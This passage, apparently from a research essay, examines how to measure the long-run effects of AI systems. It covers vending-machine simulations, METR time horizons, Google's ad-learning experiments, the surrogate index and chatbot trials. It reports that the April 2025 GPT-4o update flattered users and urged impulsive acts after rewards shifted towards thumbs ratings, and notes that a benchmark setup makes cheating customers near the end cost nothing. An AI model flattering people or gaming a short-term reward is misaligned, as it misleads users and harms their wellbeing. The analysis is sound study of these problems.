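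### Why the models lose money

In the original test, models could do each step but did worse as the run went on, which suggests that they lost track of the business. By late 2025, Andon Labs thought models were staying coherent for longer but still lacked some of the analytical skill needed for a high score. Claude Opus 4.8 later did worse than its predecessor, which Anthropic attributed partly to the model's weakness against adversarial agents, such as dishonest suppliers.

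Some behaviour does look short-sighted. In the competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Breaking the deal may bring in customers today but start a price war next week. It may also be sensible if the rivals were going to break the deal anyway. Nobody can tell from the sales figures whether the move was short-sighted, because they don't show what the model expected its rivals to do.

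The final balance also does not show whether a model failed to foresee a problem or failed to act on it. Suppose a machine runs out of cold drinks in July. The model may have failed to foresee the demand, or foreseen it and spent the money on something else, or ordered the drinks and forgotten to collect them. All three mistakes lose the same sales. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a test with vending machines at several sites, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It also describes simulations of supermarkets and online shops, one of which traces gains and losses to single actions. This could help to find the costly decision, but it would not show what the model had expected.

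A simulated year also requires less foresight than it might seem to. Sales respond to a price within days, so a model can try a price and adjust it based on the result. It can do well by repeatedly forecasting a few weeks ahead, as long as it keeps its records in order. The instructions also tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance after one year, so cheating customers in the last week carries almost no penalty, however much it would damage a business that stayed open.

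Andon Labs has since let models run real cafés, shops and radio stations. *Vending-Bench*, a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026), describes how records from these businesses can become new tests.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known "horizon" figure, from METR, estimates how long a task each model can complete, not how far ahead it can foresee consequences. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

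METR warns against reading a model's time horizon as how long it can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do many short tasks in a row, since METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The figure also doesn't indicate how far ahead a model can foresee, because a task's working time can differ greatly from its forecast horizon. An engineer may need eight hours to repair a program, but the work requires almost no forecasting because a test shows at once whether the repair works. A teacher may need only ten minutes to judge how a pupil will cope with algebra in two years.

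In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, researchers can't tell from the results at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%.

METR then revised its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and state in the title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also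 notes that training with rewards is harder where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Such choices require foresight, so weak results on them are more relevant to whether models can foresee long-run consequences than the headline figure is.

Even as a measure of working time, the horizon is approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, a model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 16 hours could then be anything from 7 to 37 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Equal ratios between horizons also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks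 are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Testing choice, competence and foresight together

A single test could separate these abilities if it recorded a model's forecasts as well as its actions. Suppose a model running a vending machine can switch to a cheaper supplier. The switch adds $300 to profits in the first month, but the drinks are worse, and from the fourth month it lowers profits by $100 a month as customers stay away. By the end of the year, the switch has cost a net $600.

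Before the model decides, the researchers ask it to forecast its year-end balance if it chooses each supplier. They can check both forecasts by running copies of the simulation, as researchers did with saved games of Freeciv. If the model chooses the cheap supplier, they give it the correct forecasts and have it decide again, as with the tutoring assistant.

| Forecast of the later loss | What the model does | With the correct forecast | Likely fault |
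|---|---|---|---|
| Misses it | Switches to the cheap supplier | Keeps the better supplier | Poor prediction |
| Correct | Switches to the cheap supplier | Still switches | Too little weight on later effects |
| Correct | Keeps the better supplier but forgets to order | No change | Losing track of the task |

The researchers would also have to vary the delay. They could start the loss in the eighth month instead of the fourth and raise it to $180 a month, which keeps the total at $900. If the model's forecasts stay accurate but it now chooses the cheap supplier, the delay has changed its choice. They could also swap the order in which the prompt lists the suppliers to see whether the choice depends on wording.

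Asking for a forecast may change what the model does, because the question draws its attention to the end of the year. A model that never considers later effects on its own could then pass. The researchers would therefore need a second set of runs without the question. Any difference between the two sets would show how much the model's foresight depends on being asked.

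## Deployed systems and the measurement of long-run effects

Researchers can rerun a simulated business with one thing changed, but a company studying how its chatbot affects people has to observe real users, usually for only a short time before it releases a new version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement,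 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

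A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Now suppose w starts at 0 and three separate changes each move 15 percentage points of the weight towards what users like immediately. Any one or two leave the candid answer ahead, but all three bring w to 45% and put the flattering answer ahead, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

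OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The update did well on the company's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

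In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This explanation is plausible, but the case can't establish it because OpenAI changed several things at once, and its two statements include no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs ratings. The company says only that these ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

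The flattery was also obvious within days, so a specific test for it would probably have caught it without a longer trial. The short objective horizon may have helped to cause the fault, but the evaluation missed it mainly because it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI withdrew the version in less than a week, so nobody knows how months of use would have affected people. Long-term satisfaction may not be the right target either, since a pupil could be satisfied for years with an assistant that does all the homework.

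### How Google measured learned inattention to ads

Google's search advertising team faced a problem that took longer to appear. Showing more ads usually brings more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Suppose a search page has two ads and users click each one 4% of the time, for 8 clicks per 100 pages. A new version has three ads, and users click each one 3.5% of the time on the first day. That rate then falls towards a level 30% lower, closing half the remaining gap every 30 days.

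| Time since the change | Clicks per 100 pages | Compared with two ads |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 10.5 | +31% |
| 2 weeks | 9.6 | +20% |
| 3 months | 7.7 | −3% |
| Long run | 7.4 | −8% |

A two-week test would favour the third ad, although it eventually loses clicks.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running the same test for longer is difficult. The effect of learning is small compared with the immediate effect of changing the ads, which also varies with the season and with other changes to the site. The team could not find a reliable way to correct for this variation by calculation, so it changed the experiment.

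After the treatment ended, the team showed both groups the same ads. The groups had also started out alike, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had experienced during the treatment. The method worked well, but it gave results only at the end, after several months.

To get earlier results, the team added another group. Each day, they gave the new version to a new random sample of people who normally saw the old one, for that day only. These people saw the same ads as those who had the new version permanently, but had no history with it. The daily difference between the two groups measured the learning as it happened. For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, learning followed roughly exponential curves, all at about the same rate.

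Hohnhold and colleagues tracked browsers rather than people, using cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. Anyone who deleted their cookies therefore dropped out of the experiment. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain their findings, partly because the quality of the ads predicted the size of the effect.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for such long-term effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

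Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. At the margin, people preferred the version with more prominent ads, which also sent more traffic to new websites. This is compatible with Google's finding that quality matters, but it shows that a company can't assume fewer ads will be better for users of another product.

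Google's team also used its experiments to predict the long-term effects of new changes from short-term measurements. An experiment usually took about three months, so even Google had very few examples to learn from. The predictions worked for many changes to the ads themselves, but the effects of changes to the page design were much harder to predict.

Social media companies have run comparisons over longer periods. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes a nine-year experiment based on Facebook's holdout group, a set of users who don't get the changes the company tests on everyone else. The group lets Facebook measure the combined effect of the thousands of tests it runs.

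### The argument about alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google describe a problem they call alignment myopia. They argue that chatbot developers who rely on methods such as RLHF assume that what people prefer in the moment also benefits them and society over time. But people's preferences change, conflict with one another and lean towards immediate satisfaction, so training can favour answers that please people now and harm them through repeated use.

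They discuss possible harms to thinking, relationships, emotional well-being, and people's sense of identity and control. In each area, they argue, the benefit appears during the conversation and easily affects the user's rating, while the harm builds up later. For example, someone who gets a finished essay in seconds is likely to rate the answer highly, but may lose practice at writing and the feeling that the work is their own. If many people do this, they may also add less to the shared knowledge that others rely on.

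Denton and colleagues do not say that training objectives are the only cause, and they accept that carefully designed AI tutoring can support learning. They also point out that extending an objective's horizon can repeat the mistake. For example, operators of recommender systems moved from counting clicks to estimating long-term value, but they mostly measure that value by whether users keep coming back, so a habit-forming product scores well whether or not it helps anyone. *Constitutional AI*, which trains models on written principles, relies less on users' preferences but still generally evaluates one answer at a time.

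The mechanism is plausible, but some of the evidence cited for long-term harm is weaker than the argument needs. The paper's evidence of damage to learning includes the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, which took a single sitting. Its evidence of long-term withdrawal and loneliness includes the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, where the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect. A year-long study of cancer specialists is closer to the time span in question. It found that early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

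### Trials of chatbots over several weeks

The clearest support comes from a three-week experiment on flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the flattering version consistently found it more helpful and felt more understood by it than those with the neutral version. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.

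This is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The flattered group did not spend less time with other people, feel significantly less understood by them, or change in intellectual humility. The comparison is between two styles of chatbot, so it provides little evidence about whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

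Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that trained its chatbot on such choices would therefore favour the style that slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives over three weeks, which is the divergence Denton and colleagues describe.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment comparing chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank with repeated use. After a month, the experiment found no harm to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard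 deviations. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect over one month unlikely, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the interval for emotional health.

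There is also some evidence against the fear that AI companions are inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

People who choose to use AI companions may differ from people whom researchers assign to use them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed existing users twice. According to its subtitle, sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction. But among those still using their chatbot at the second survey, heavier earlier use had no significant direct link to later well-being (estimate −0.02, interval −0.13 to 0.09). Well-being at the first survey was by far the best predictor. An indirect effect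 through human contact could still exist if something else offset it. The comparison also leaves out everyone who stopped, who may have done so because the chatbot made them feel worse or because they no longer needed it.

Some changes occur simply because people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Repeated use changed people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, more than personalisation did. Without the third group, the researchers might have attributed to personalisation changes that happened without it.

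Together, the trials show that a chatbot people like more in the moment isn't necessarily better for them a few weeks later. They show little sign of large average harm over that time. None of the trials lasted much longer than a month, so it is still unknown whether small effects grow, fade or stay the same over years.

### Estimating a late effect early

Waiting years for results is often impractical, so researchers look for a surrogate outcome, an early measurement from which they can estimate a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, may use the size of a tumour to estimate how long patients will survive. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine several early measurements into one estimate of a long-term effect.

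The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from a new experiment, in which researchers know who received the treatment and have the early measurements, but not the late outcome. The second is an older set of records that contains both the early measurements and the late outcome, but doesn't need to include anyone who received the treatment. Researchers use the older records to learn how the early measurements predict the late outcome, predict that outcome for everyone in the new experiment, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

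Let S stand for the early measurements, X for facts about each person from before the experiment, and Y for the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the older records for people with given values of S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

If the new experiment assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is

(average of μ(S, X) with the treatment) − (average of μ(S, X) without it).

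This is right only if two further assumptions hold, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that, among people with the same S and X, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict Y. In practice, the treatment's whole effect on Y must pass through the early measurements. Comparability means that S and X predict Y in the same way in the experiment as in the older records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, organisers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues then set aside the late results from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how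 early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment, and used this relationship to estimate the effect in Riverside.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the programme's average effect so far was almost twice its nine-year effect, because the benefit later declined. The surrogate index came close to the nine-year effect seven and a half years early. It can also give a more precise estimate than the real outcome, because it leaves out later changes in people's lives unrelated to the programme.

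The task was easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters already observed. Over the remaining 30 quarters, the actual effect was about 5.3 points and the index implied about 5.0, which is still a good forecast. But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year result. Someone who stopped after three quarters would have estimated 4.2 points and could not have known that this was too low.

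The late results also provided a check on the two assumptions. Among people with the same results in the first six quarters, the programme made almost no further difference to the outcome, as surrogacy requires. Comparability did not hold. Among people with the same early results and background, employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than at the other sites, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate was still good because the gap was fairly small.

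Early data narrow down the long-run effect much less without the assumptions. If surrogacy might fail in any way, the six quarters of data are compatible with an effect anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If comparability might fail, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers build a library of early measurements that have matched long-term results in past studies. Such a library would help with another job-training programme, but less with a product that has no close predecessor.

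### When the product changes what an early result means

Suppose the tutoring company has old records of pupils who worked without its assistant. In these records, each extra percentage point on homework is associated with an extra half point on the algebra exam two years later. The company then runs a six-week trial in which the assistant raises homework scores from 70% to 90%. The surrogate index forecasts a gain of 10 points on the exam.

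The actual effect is a loss of 4 points, because the assistant supplied many of the answers. A homework score of 90% used to show that a pupil understood the subject, but with the assistant it no longer does. Two pupils with the same score have different prospects if only one of them has the assistant. The surrogacy assumption therefore fails, and adding more pupils or more old records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

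A better early measurement can repair much of this. Suppose the company also gives a test without help, on which pupils with the assistant score 52% and the others 60%. In the old records, an extra point on this test goes with 0.7 exam points among pupils with equal homework scores. An extra point on homework goes with only 0.1 exam points among pupils with equal test scores. The new forecast is

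0.1 × 20 + 0.7 × (−8) = −3.6 points,

which is close to the true loss of 4. The remaining 0.4 comes from something that neither score captures, such as pupils giving up sooner when a problem is hard.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative ads but not for misleading ones, so a company that relies on clicks will overrate misleading ads. Measuring the time people spend on the website as well reduces the error. They note that using several tests can likewise reduce the problem of teachers preparing pupils for one particular test.

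Comparability can fail even when the company's own product is harmless. For example, every pupil in the new trial might already use another chatbot at home, weakening the link between homework and exam scores in both groups to 0.1 exam points per homework point. If the assistant then raises homework scores by 5 points, a forecast based on the old records would be a gain of 2.5 points on the exam, but the real gain would be 0.5.

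Using the index as a training reward would make these failures more likely. A model trained to raise both the test score and homework could learn to drill pupils on the kinds of question the test contains. As in performative prediction, relying on the forecast would change the relation that made it accurate. The company should therefore keep following some pupils to the real exam, even if the index has worked well so far.

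### Designing a long evaluation

If the company runs the two-year trial, it will need a group that doesn't get the assistant, and probably another that keeps the old version. If pupils share answers with classmates, assigning individual pupils would blur the difference between the groups, so the company should assign whole schools. Google's experiments had a related limit. Because they assigned browsers, they could measure how users changed but not how advertisers responded.

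A trial that assigns whole schools needs many more pupils than one that assigns individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a trial that assigns individuals needs roughly 16/d² people in each group, or 400 for the effect of 0.20 that Ibrahim and colleagues found. If the company assigns schools of 100 pupils each, and results within a school have a correlation of 0.05, it has to multiply that number by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. It then needs 24 schools in each group instead of 4. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take 16 times as many schools.

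At set dates, pupils in all groups should do the same work without any assistant. This adapts Google's method of showing everyone identical ads at the end, and it separates what pupils have learned from the help they get during the task. The method of giving some people the new version for just one day is harder to copy. A tutoring assistant that remembers pupils will behave differently with someone it has taught for a year, so the two groups would no longer be using the same product. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by clearing the chatbot's memory after every conversation, but a company that sells memory as a feature would then be testing a different product from the one it sells.

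Measuring only at the start and end would hide how the effect develops. A loss that appears after one month and stays constant calls for a different response from one that doubles every term. But frequent tests can themselves improve learning, so the company could test some randomly chosen schools every term and the rest only at the end.

Pupils who drop out of the study can distort its results. Suppose half the pupils in each group are strong and would score 80 on the exam, and half are weak and would score 40. The assistant has no effect on anyone's score, but half of the weak pupils who receive it leave the study. The average among those who remain is 66.7, compared with 60 in the other group, so the assistant seems to have raised results by almost 7 points. Akbulut and colleagues excluded people who missed any of the five daily sessions, which is manageable over a week but would be risky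 over two years. The company should instead get exam results from the schools for every pupil it assigned to either group, including those who stopped using the assistant.

A trial should also state its main outcome before it begins. If it measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the assistant affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual test for significance. Ibrahim and colleagues registered their plans in advance and corrected for multiple comparisons, but they labelled social satisfaction an exploratory measure, so their finding on it still needs to be repeated in a trial where it is the main outcome. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial of the companion chatbot Replika, also set out its hypotheses beforehand, included a group without AI, and checked every day that participants did their assigned task.

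The choice of outcome depends partly on values. Parents may care most about exam results, teachers about independence and pupils about having less stress. Denton and colleagues argue that developers should state whose welfare they are trying to improve and over what period. Fixing the outcome in advance forces the company to make these choices before it knows which would make its product look best.

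Model updates are a harder problem in a long trial. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and at that rate a two-year trial would include ten. If the company keeps the trial version unchanged, it learns the effect of a product it may have stopped selling. If it lets every update through, it measures their combined effect. That may be useful to a school considering a subscription, but it doesn't show which version helped or harmed.

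The company could run both kinds of group alongside the schools without the assistant, and record which version produced each reply. If it has to correct a dangerous fault during the trial, it should make the same correction in every group that uses the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues similarly changed their chatbot's instructions in all three conditions after finding in a pilot that it was making conversations more emotional.

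After a major update, the company could also add a new set of schools to the trial instead of restarting it. The first set would show whether test results after six weeks predict exam results two years later. If the same relation holds in the second set, the company has some reason to rely on the six-week results for a third. Otherwise, it must wait for the exam again.
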